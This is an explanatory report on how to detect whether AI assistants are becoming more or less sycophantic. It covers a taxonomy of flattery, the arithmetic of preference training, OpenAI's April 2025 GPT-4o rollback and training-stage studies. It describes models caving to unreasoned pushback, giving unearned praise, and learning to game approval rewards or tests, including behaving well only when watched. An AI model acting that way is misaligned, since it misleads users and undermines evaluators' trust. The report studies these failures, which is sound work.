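# Leading indicators of whether AI assistants are becoming more or less sycophantic

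## What sycophancy is and what makes a signal a leading indicator

Sycophancy in an AI assistant is the tendency to agree with, validate or praise a user more than the facts or merits warrant. Researchers have measured it in the language models behind these assistants since at least 2022. It drew wide public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. El País' *Cuando la IA te da siempre la razón* recounts that OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because ChatGPT had become too affirming.

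OpenAI and Anthropic both report that their newer models flatter less. Outsiders have reason to want other evidence, because both companies profit when people enjoy a conversation and return. In principle, that evidence could include how a company scores replies in training, whether a bad test result can delay a launch, what independent tests find, and how long users stay. Some of these change before any user could notice a difference, while others change only after people have been harmed.

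### The forms it takes

The plainest case of sycophancy is when an assistant gives the right answer, then drops it because the user objects without giving a reason. A report by UNESCO and University College London found that many models do this with facts about climate change, according to TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert*. An assistant can also take the user's side in a quarrel. *SyPS* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects sycophancy, uses posts from the online forum "Am I the Asshole" whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and counts a reply as sycophantic if it says they were not. An assistant can also give unearned praise. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an Anthropic study of five assistants, found that feedback on the same argument was more positive when the user said they liked it, as El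 País describes.

The word comes from the Greek for "fig" and "to reveal", and it traditionally implies a flatterer with something to gain, as Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, explain. AI researchers have mostly dropped the motive, which nobody can observe in a model's output, and use the word for a pattern in the replies. That leaves a lot of room. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers to see what their authors had actually been measuring, and sorted the behaviors along two lines. One is the object of the deference, which may be the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or the user as a person (traits or feelings). The other is whether the deference is explicit, as in open agreement or praise, or implicit, carried by framing, omission or tone. Dividing positions into verifiable and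 subjective ones, and the person into traits and emotions, gives eight cells, with this many papers in each:

| | Position: verifiable | Position: subjective | Person: traits | Person: emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

A paper can fall into several cells, so the counts add up to 130. Only 33 concern implicit behavior, and only six concern implicit behavior toward the person, such as quietly lowering the standard for someone's work or leaving out a criticism that would sting. The counts are lopsided because a question with a known answer makes a simple test, while an omission leaves nothing to mark wrong. A small trial in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* shows the difficulty. ChatGPT agreed with "part of that" when told that social media had made people happier, and answered "Broadly, yes" when told in a fresh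 conversation that it had made them lonelier. Both replies added sensible qualifications, and neither looks sycophantic on its own. The tilt toward the user's view appears only when someone compares the two replies, which an ordinary user has no reason to do.

Use of AI assistants is growing in an area where research is thin. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI data showing that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer ChatGPT requests and that advice overtook writing as a use. Advice is one of the settings where Ye and colleagues expect the subtle and personal forms of sycophancy to arise.

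They also surveyed 106 researchers who had written on sycophancy or neighboring subjects, 47 of whom had written reviewed papers. Of these experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they agreed much less about what it is. Each rated 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Switching from a correct to an incorrect position after pushback averaged highest, at 2.13. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, but omitting feedback that might hurt the user's feelings averaged only 0.39. Deference to a position scored about the same whether implicit (1.20) or explicit (1.13), while flattery of the person scored much higher when explicit (1.15) than when implicit (0.14). Experts' ratings of the same behavior varied widely, with differences between the behaviors explaining only about 18% of the variation in individual ratings.

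The sample was 84% academic and 68% American, and the contrast between open and subtle flattery is not statistically significant under one alternative coding of the negative ratings, so the finding that experts disagree is more reliable than the exact boundary. Many of these experts would not consider an assistant sycophantic for never telling a novelist that the book is dull. Company rules and draft laws don't define the boundary clearly either. Ye and colleagues found that neither OpenAI's published specification for its models nor Anthropic's constitution for Claude clearly addresses the implicit forms. California's SB 1119, a 2026 bill on companion chatbots and children, defines excessive sycophancy by its effect on a user's autonomy but doesn't specify which behaviors have that effect.

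*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) instead classifies replies by what the model aligns itself with, how the reply accommodates the user, and how severe the consequences are. The eight-cell grid has the advantage of showing what a given test can and cannot detect. It also helps explain why one well-known benchmark ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model and another ranks it as the least. Claims that sycophancy has fallen are incomplete unless they specify which form.

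### Preference training and the two pressures

Of the surveyed experts, 88.7% attribute sycophancy mainly to preference training. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and fine-tune it on examples of good replies. People, or models standing in for them, then compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a second system that scores replies so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters would choose one over the other. Further training makes high-scoring replies more likely, while limiting how far the assistant can drift from its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized version in which a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β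 is the strength of the training. Suppose a model facing a user's false belief agrees 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and agreeing replies score one point higher. The share of agreeing replies rises to about 40% if β is 1, and to about 65% if β is 2.

Even a mild preference for agreement among raters can make an assistant sycophantic without anyone intending it, because the reward model learns the preference and training amplifies it. To see how often reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user signals a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Selecting replies by reward then increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.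 Large companies' internal reward models may behave differently, but the result shows that preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on what raters reward.

Looking only at the reward would probably miss part of the cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 versions of open models from five families, from base model to release. Every base model already favored an answer that someone in the prompt had claimed was right, and did so more strongly when that person was a professor than when they were an unreliable stranger. Base models seldom dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every later version did so more often. In Tülu-3, this tendency was strongest after fine-tuning on example replies, and preference training then reduced it. In OLMo-2, it grew at each stage.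 These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the pattern may not hold for a large assistant giving advice.

What a developer chooses to reward depends on what it stands to gain or lose. Engagement pressure means the commercial and training incentives to get users to rate replies highly, stay longer and return. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo asking staff to work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization, Newsday reported. The company has since built an advertising business inside ChatGPT that reaches more than 40 countries and brings in revenue at an annual rate of about $1 billion, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua's *Реклама в ChatGPT вже приносить OpenAI мільярд доларів у річному вимірі*. OpenAI says that ads do not influence the answers, but even if that is true, ad revenue depends on users coming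 back.

Anti-sycophancy pressure is the sum of the research, reputational, legal and internal incentives to reduce sycophancy. Plaintiffs had filed at least 13 lawsuits against OpenAI by October 2026 over alleged harm from GPT-4o, the model that the April 2025 update altered, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, consulted mental-health professionals, and reported that its successor, GPT-5, cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds.

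The two pressures conflict only to the extent that users like flattery. If people left an assistant that flattered them, developers who wanted to keep them would have reason enough to train the flattery out. About three-quarters of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed think users prefer sycophantic replies, but this is opinion rather than measurement. Much of the argument depends on whether they are right about months of use as well as a single reply.

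It can be hard to tell whether a single event points toward more sycophancy or less. The "code red" memo looks like engagement pressure, but Fortune (2025) reported that it also delayed OpenAI's advertising plans. A "more personal" assistant might remember a user's allergies or share the user's prejudices.

### Leading and lagging signals

A leading indicator changes before the behavior of released assistants does, or before the harm is visible, while a lagging indicator changes only after the behavior has reached users. The signals of sycophancy follow a causal chain that starts with the reward used in training. If a developer gives more weight to users' clicks, this will affect the next model before anyone uses it. The release rule then determines whether a poor result on a sycophancy test can stop a launch. The next link is the model's behavior, which benchmarks and developers' studies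 of real conversations are meant to measure. Users then react by staying, leaving or paying, and reported harm comes last, in complaints, news stories and court filings.

Whether a signal is a leading indicator depends on the event it is meant to predict. A benchmark that an outside group runs on launch day is too late to warn of the launch, but it may come long before the first lawsuit. Retention, the share of users still using a product after a given time, lags behind the model those people are using, but it is a leading indicator for the next model if the developer uses it to train or choose that model.

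The earliest links are the hardest to see. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for dashboards of leading indicators on a different question, the automation of AI research, and notes that many of the most informative ones are proprietary to the companies. The makeup of a training reward is also proprietary, and outsiders mostly learn about it when a developer chooses to explain what it did, which tends to happen after something has gone wrong.

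A signal's early place in the chain also doesn't prove that it predicts anything. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) correlated each of two proposed warning measures for organizations that run many AI agents with the rate of incidents one month later. The correlations were about 0.6 for a medium-sized organization but about −0.5 for a large one. They were negative in the large organization because incidents had leveled off while the measures kept rising, so anyone relying on the measures there would have wrongly expected incidents to keep increasing.

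The first of three tests for sorting the signals is how early a signal moves relative to when someone could still act on it. If the public learns of a change in the reward only from an apology after launch, the change was an early signal only for the developer.

The second test is how closely the signal follows the behavior, which depends heavily on small choices in the measurement. When Yao and colleagues put "I think the answer is X" in front of a question, the post-trained models switched to the wrong answer on 12–52% of the items they otherwise got right. When they sent the same sentence as a reply, after the model had answered, the figure was 61–100%. A test that used only the first arrangement would have missed much of this caving. The choice of cases matters too. The Bulgarian broadcaster БНТ Новини reported in *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* that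 researchers in Würzburg wrote 192 prompts in which a person describes manipulative, selfish or reckless conduct and asks for approval. The chatbots objected nine times in ten. The agreement turned up in the morally gray cases, which are presumably the ones on which people most want a second opinion. A model would score well on a benchmark made of flagrant cases, but the score would have little bearing on its ordinary conversations.

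The third test is how much a developer would have to spend or give up to produce the signal without changing how sycophantic its models are. A sentence in a launch announcement takes almost no effort. A low sycophancy score on a public test takes more, though a developer can train for the test. A company that held back a finished model because it flatters users would lose revenue and might fall behind competitors, so one indifferent to sycophancy would be unlikely to do it for show.

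### How much a signal should change one's mind

After applying these tests to a signal, we can use its likelihood ratio to help decide how much weight to give it. This ratio is the probability of seeing the signal if sycophancy is rising, divided by the probability of seeing it if sycophancy is not rising. Multiplying the prior odds that sycophancy is rising by this ratio gives the updated odds.

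Suppose someone starts with even odds that sycophancy is rising, then learns that a developer has begun training on users' clicks. If that news is three times as likely when sycophancy is rising as when it is not, the odds become 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. A second signal of the same strength from a separate source would raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. But a signal that derives from the first, such as a newspaper article repeating the developer's announcement, would leave the probability at 75%, because once the announcement is out, the article is equally likely whether or not sycophancy is rising.

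It is easy to count the same measurement more than once when reading news about AI. The Digital Trends article draws on a Wall Street Journal report, so a reader who saw OpenAI's two-thirds figure in both, and again in a company post, would be seeing one measurement three times. The article also cites a study from City University of New York and King's College London and another from Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab. Those groups ran their own tests, so their results add some evidence, but they examined how models respond to delusional beliefs and users at risk, which only partly overlaps with sycophancy. Most real signals are also only partly independent, so their ratios should fall between those for a fully independent signal and a copy.

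How easy a signal is to fake affects the same ratio. Suppose a developer whose model had become less sycophantic would publish a reassuring figure nine times in ten, and a developer whose model had not would still find one to publish eight times in ten. The ratio in favor of improvement is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1, so someone at even odds should raise their probability of improvement from 50% to 53%. All these inputs are invented, and for real signals they can only be rough guesses. The exercise is still useful because it makes people ask what they would have expected to see if the opposite were true.

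### Goodhart's law

A likelihood ratio changes over time because developers respond to the benchmarks. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on auditing in British universities, cited in FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*.

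Sycophancy is arguably an example of Goodhart's law. User approval is a fair measure of whether an assistant has helped, as long as nobody trains on it. An assistant trained hard enough on approval learns to do whatever earns it, helpful or not. The law also applies to the tests that developers and critics use to detect sycophancy.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of intelligent agents, describes four ways this can happen, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The first and mildest is that a measure never matches a goal perfectly, so the model with the best score has probably had some luck. The second is that the match can hold over the normal range but fail outside it. For example, training a model to withstand pushback may help at first, but if the developer keeps going, it may overcorrect the model into rejecting valid corrections. The third is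 causal, where the measure and the goal are correlated only because something else drives both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, but a model trained toward length writes longer answers that are no better. The fourth is adversarial, where the system under test manipulates the measure, as a model might if it recognized a test and behaved well only during it.

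The causal version has a close counterpart in sycophancy testing. A model that knows its subject will hold its answers firmly, but training can also make a model firmer with little change in accuracy, so a low rate of changed answers isn't reliable evidence of independence. Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied the models' lead for their preferred answers by a factor of about two to twenty, while accuracy moved by only a few points on three of the four question sets. When the prompt included a user's claim, the firmer models changed their answers less often but gave the claim no less weight, and they were also harder to correct when wrong. A developer that rewarded a low rate of changed answers could therefore make its models more stubborn and report the result as greater honesty.

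How much damage this does varies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it makes the true goal worse. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are, and that the strong form can occur when they are common enough. Nobody knows in advance how large those gaps will be for a sycophancy benchmark, but evaluators can still ask when developers began to train against a given test and give its later scores less weight than its earlier ones.

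## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: which signals moved first

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of an assistant becoming more sycophantic. The company published two accounts of it within a week, and reporters later interviewed people who worked there at the time. These sources show fairly precisely what OpenAI knew before the release and what everyone else could see.

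### Before the release

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had revised its personality several times since launching it in May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how these updates worked. Staff often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in one model. During training, several reward signals scored each reply on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users liked it. The weight of each signal shaped the finished model's behavior.

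The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the clicks had probably added to the problem because users sometimes favor agreeable replies. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a simpler diagnosis, that OpenAI had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. In both accounts, the reward changed before any test result did, and the public didn't know about the change.

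The new model did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts covering areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The good scores were therefore almost no evidence about whether the model was sycophantic, since both a flattering model and a candid one could have earned them. OpenAI's published specification for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

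The A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions of a model, did show a change. Engineers had narrowed many candidates down to a handful, and one that staff called HH stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model was better. But people may return to an assistant because it is useful or because it flatters them, and the ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage that the company was tracking can rise in either case.

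The only warning before launch came from people who had talked to the model at length. OpenAI has experienced staff try out each new version in what it calls a "vibe check", and some of them felt that this one was slightly off. According to OpenAI, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal review. Whether testers named sycophancy matters because managers can investigate a specific fault more easily than a feeling that something is off.

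OpenAI launched the model anyway, on the strength of users' reactions in the A/B tests.

### From release to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* entry for April 25 listed better use of memory, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive in conversation. It didn't mention the new reward. OpenAI also published no new benchmark results because it considered the improvements hard to quantify, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025).

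The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on April 26 that Altman had announced the update improved the model's personality, but conceded that it "glazes too much", meaning it flatters. Users were complaining by the weekend. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

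OpenAI monitored early usage, user feedback and other internal signals for two days, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This was a quick way to limit the damage, but it did not change the trained model. On Monday, April 28, the company began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. All users were back on an older version by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

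OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out that Tuesday. It attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and the blogger Simon Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". In a much fuller account on May 2, OpenAI acknowledged the added reward, the missing sycophancy test and the testers' doubts, and called the launch "the wrong call". It also admitted that it had not announced the update proactively because it expected the change to be subtle, and promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking future launches. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an essay on LessWrong, welcomes the disclosure but objects that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward.

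The table lists the signals in the order in which they moved.

| Signal | When it moved | Direction | Visible to outsiders? | Heeded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward | During training | Toward more sycophancy | Not until the May 2 account | No |
| Offline evaluations | Before April 24 | Generally good, with no measure of sycophancy | No | Yes, as support for launching |
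| A/B tests | Before April 24 | Users liked the model and returned more, which OpenAI read as improvement | No | Yes, they decided the launch |
| Expert testers | Before April 24 | Something was off | No | No |
| User complaints | April 25–27 | More sycophancy | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's monitoring after release | April 26–27 | Behavior below expectations | No | Yes, with a new prompt on April 27 and a rollback from April 28 |
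| OpenAI's published explanations | April 29 and May 2 | Confirmed the rise | Yes | They came after the rollback |

The public learned of these events in almost the reverse of their causal order. OpenAI changed the reward first, but outsiders didn't hear about that until last, a week after the release. User complaints were the first public sign that the update had gone wrong, and they came after OpenAI had released it in a product that 500 million people used each week. Complaints therefore gave early warning of the rollback and the explanations, but not of the release.

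OpenAI's A/B tests were both the most influential and the most misleading of its internal signals before launch. Without them, the company would have had only uninformative offline scores and some uneasy experts, and it might well have delayed the launch.

### What a single case can show

This single case is weak evidence that developers should trust their expert testers over the numbers. People outside OpenAI know about these testers' doubts only because the update failed. Had it gone well, the company would have had little reason to publish them. To judge how well the testers' doubts work as an early warning, we would need to know how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, and neither of OpenAI's accounts includes that figure.

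Suppose testers object to 80% of sycophantic updates. An objection then multiplies the odds of a problem by eight if they also object to 10% of harmless updates, but by only about 1.3 if they object to 60% of them. The 80% is also a guess, because one success in one trial rules out only success rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The case against the A/B tests is stronger because it doesn't depend on the outcome alone. There is a clear reason why flattery would raise the same measures as usefulness, and it applies to other updates too. OpenAI had relied on such measures before, in August 2024, when it announced a GPT-4o update that its experiments and feedback had shown users "tend to prefer" but said it could not yet explain exactly how the replies differed. Users' preference for that update doesn't show that it was harmless, though it may have been.

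The April change was also unusually easy to see, since users could compare one week's ChatGPT with the previous week's. Sycophancy had probably been rising more slowly for some time. The blogger Sean Goedecke wrote at the time of the update, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, that people had been making fun of OpenAI's models for it "for months". Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates rather than one. In March, he and other executives had received many emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. He asked colleagues to look into the emails, but ChatGPT's personality stayed the same.

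Users' preferences had shaped the model before the April reward. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a post by the blogger ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, collected in ChatGPT millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. If the report is right, the thumbs-up reward added to a method that already favored replies users liked, and anyone watching only for the new reward would have started too late.

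The rollback did little about the slower rise in sycophancy. OpenAI went back to its late March version, known internally as GG, which was one of the updates Altman had called too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company went back no further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding. Two weeks later, Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* found little evidence that OpenAI had fixed anything. TechRadar reports that Reddit users have continued to argue over whether later versions of ChatGPT flatter less or just less obviously.

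An A/B test that measures sycophancy can still miss gradual change if it compares each version only with the one before it. If five updates each raise the share of sycophantic replies by three percentage points, the total rise is 15 points, but each comparison shows only three, which a company might reasonably accept in exchange for better coding. Comparing every version with the same early model would reveal the full rise.

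Private monitoring can prompt a rollback without a public outcry. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. The update was meant to improve the length of replies, and the fault was apparently unrelated to sycophancy. Similar monitoring for flattery might still have shortened the April episode, although it too would have started only after users had the model.

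### GPT-5 and the complaints about coldness

In August 2025 OpenAI faced the opposite complaint when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. This time it had measured sycophancy beforehand. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports that on a fixed set of messages chosen because they might draw out sycophancy, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These measurements are probably the basis for the "more than two-thirds" reduction that OpenAI still cites.

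Within days, users were protesting. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that many users had come to rely on the older models as therapists, friends or romantic partners. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI quickly let paying subscribers use GPT-4o again. It planned to track subscribers' use of the older models when deciding how long to keep them, according to The Decoder (2025).

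OpenAI then made GPT-5 itself warmer. In the announcement, quoted in a post on its developer forum titled *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company promised small touches such as "Good question" and reported no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. The forum user complained that "Great question!" was now appearing where it hadn't before. This praise is mild, but the model may give it whether or not the question is good. OpenAI gave no figures in the announcement that would let outsiders check how it had distinguished warmth from sycophancy.

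Commercial pressure became explicit in October, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took account of users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

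OpenAI kept adjusting its models in both directions. It made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026 and more "measured and grounded" in February, the same month it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In March it reduced GPT-5.3 Instant's use of teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which seem better suited to keeping a conversation going than to answering a question.

In August, outsiders had measured sycophancy at launch, before the complaints began. In April the complaints came first, and OpenAI had no such measurement to publish. OpenAI responded to complaints within days both times, although sycophancy had risen before the April complaints and fallen before the August ones. A surge of complaints is therefore a fairly good sign that a developer will change something, but only the content of the complaints can suggest whether sycophancy has risen or fallen.

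Even the content of complaints is hard to interpret in the August case, because OpenAI changed so much at once. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* also attributes the backlash to poor performance and to faults in the system that chose which model answered. A count of angry posts would have combined people who missed GPT-4o's flattery with people who wanted a model that worked.

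## What the training reward is made of

A developer chooses the reward before training a model, so a change in the reward comes before any change in behavior that a test could detect. When OpenAI added thumbs-up clicks to its reward in April 2025, it did not yet have a new model to test.

A reward source is any data or judge that supplies the score a model is trained to increase. It can be users' clicks, the choices of paid raters, a written rubric that another model applies, or a program that checks whether an answer is right. Developers often combine several sources, and how much weight they give each one can matter as much as which ones they choose.

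### How a small change in weight can matter

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a candid or a flattering reply to someone's business plan. In this example, with invented scores, the candid reply gets 1.0 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while the flattering one gets 0.6 and 1.0. The reward is (1 − w) × quality + w × approval, where w is the weight on approval. With β set to 10 in the formula from Shapira and colleagues, training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(10 × reward), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

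| Weight on approval (w) | Reward, candid reply | Reward, flattering reply | Share of flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 73% |

Raising w from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 22 percentage points to the flattering share, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 46. The quality scores don't change, so a developer could truthfully say that its quality reward still favors candor. The effect also depends on how hard the developer trains. With weaker training (0.2 instead of 0.1 in the exponent), raising w from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the flattering share only from 38% to 62%.

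A developer can counteract this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example with w at 0.5, that penalty is 0.1, which makes the two rewards equal again. This method requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a model trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

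Meta has tried something close to this example on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of a model for the Meta AI chatbot, trained using a reward model that predicted whether a user would leave a heart on a reply. The researchers kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and set the weight on hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In live A/B tests with at least a million prompts per version, the smaller weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. Average helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16%, respectively.

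The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The models also said goodbye more, because users often leave a heart when ending a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.0% and 2.8%, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said it turn after turn. A reward for approval can therefore cut conversations short, which is a reason not to treat approval and engagement as the same thing.

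Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy, so the experiment doesn't show that hearts cause it. But their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so it would have done little to discourage pleasant but false ones. Training each version took one or two days, so outsiders have very little time to react to a change in the reward, even if they hear of it at once.

### When yielding appears during training

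A reward can only be an early signal of behavior that it affects. Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to claims in the prompt. Post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning on example replies and preference training, did little to change which speakers and wordings swayed the models more. The direction of the difference was the same in a base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 comparisons, though post-training often made the difference larger.

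The base models seldom dropped an answer because the user objected. When the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, the released models dropped more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. On this evidence, post-training creates most of this behavior.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) concludes instead that most lineages already yielded to user pressure before post-training. It covers a much larger set of 741 checkpoints (saved stages of training) across 30 lineages. Huang and Cai gave models short moral accounts, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, then had the user disagree, express doubt or make a neutral remark. The neutral remark served as a control, so that they could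 count only the extra changes of verdict that pressure produced. They needed this control because models sometimes changed the verdict without any pressure, as OLMo-3 7B did 46% of the time at one stage of pretraining.

Differences in method explain some of this conflict. Yao and colleagues asked models to defend their own correct answers to factual questions, while Huang and Cai asked them to defend someone else's verdicts on moral questions. In Huang and Cai's main measure, the user also names the opposite verdict. When the user named an alternative in Yao and colleagues' tests, at least one base model, Llama-3.1, switched about half the time.

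What counts as a base model also matters, because pretraining can include instruction-style data. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra changes of verdict rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, soon after its developers added such data to the later part of pretraining. Some of the sycophancy measured before post-training may therefore come from examples of assistants answering people. That can't be the whole explanation, because another model, K2-Horizon, showed extra changes of verdict from its first available checkpoint.

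Post-training then changed the amount of yielding by a median of 11 points across 29 lineages, upward in some and downward in others. Its more consistent effect was to determine which questions a model yields on. Hermes-3 and Meta's own Llama-3.1 Instruct come from the same 8-billion-parameter base. When the user disagreed about the peanut cookies, the probability of dropping the verdict rose from 12% to 94% for Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's model.

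Huang and Cai listed the fifth of questions on which pressure most affected Tülu-3 70B. A list made from the same model just after preference training was 90% accurate, but one made from a sibling model with the same base was only 50% accurate. After a change in post-training, such as a new reward, an average score could stay flat while the model became unreliable on a new set of questions. Auditors whose test had focused on the old weak spots would then need to find the new ones.

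### What preference data rewards

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that raters like agreement and models learn to supply it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether raters like agreement, using three public sets of human choices. They scored how far each reply endorsed the user's claim and separately recorded whether the claim deserved endorsement. Their automated grader matched human judgments on about 92% of the examples they checked.

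In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples raters in five countries. Much of this preference was for agreeing with valid claims, which is appropriate. But on invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

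The Chatbot Arena figure fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that rewards will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. That person may share the misconception in the prompt, or enjoy hearing it confirmed. Thumbs-up clicks also come from the person who wrote the prompt. The three datasets differ in too many other ways to show whether the conjecture is correct, but a disclosure of only "human feedback" omits whether the raters also wrote the prompts.

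Inspecting the preferred replies for flattery may not be enough either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced OLMo 3 7B's habit of giving in to users back to data that contained almost no examples of it. The model's developers had used direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant without a separate reward model, making the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The share of correct answers that the model abandoned when a user objected rose from 12% before this stage to 32% after it.

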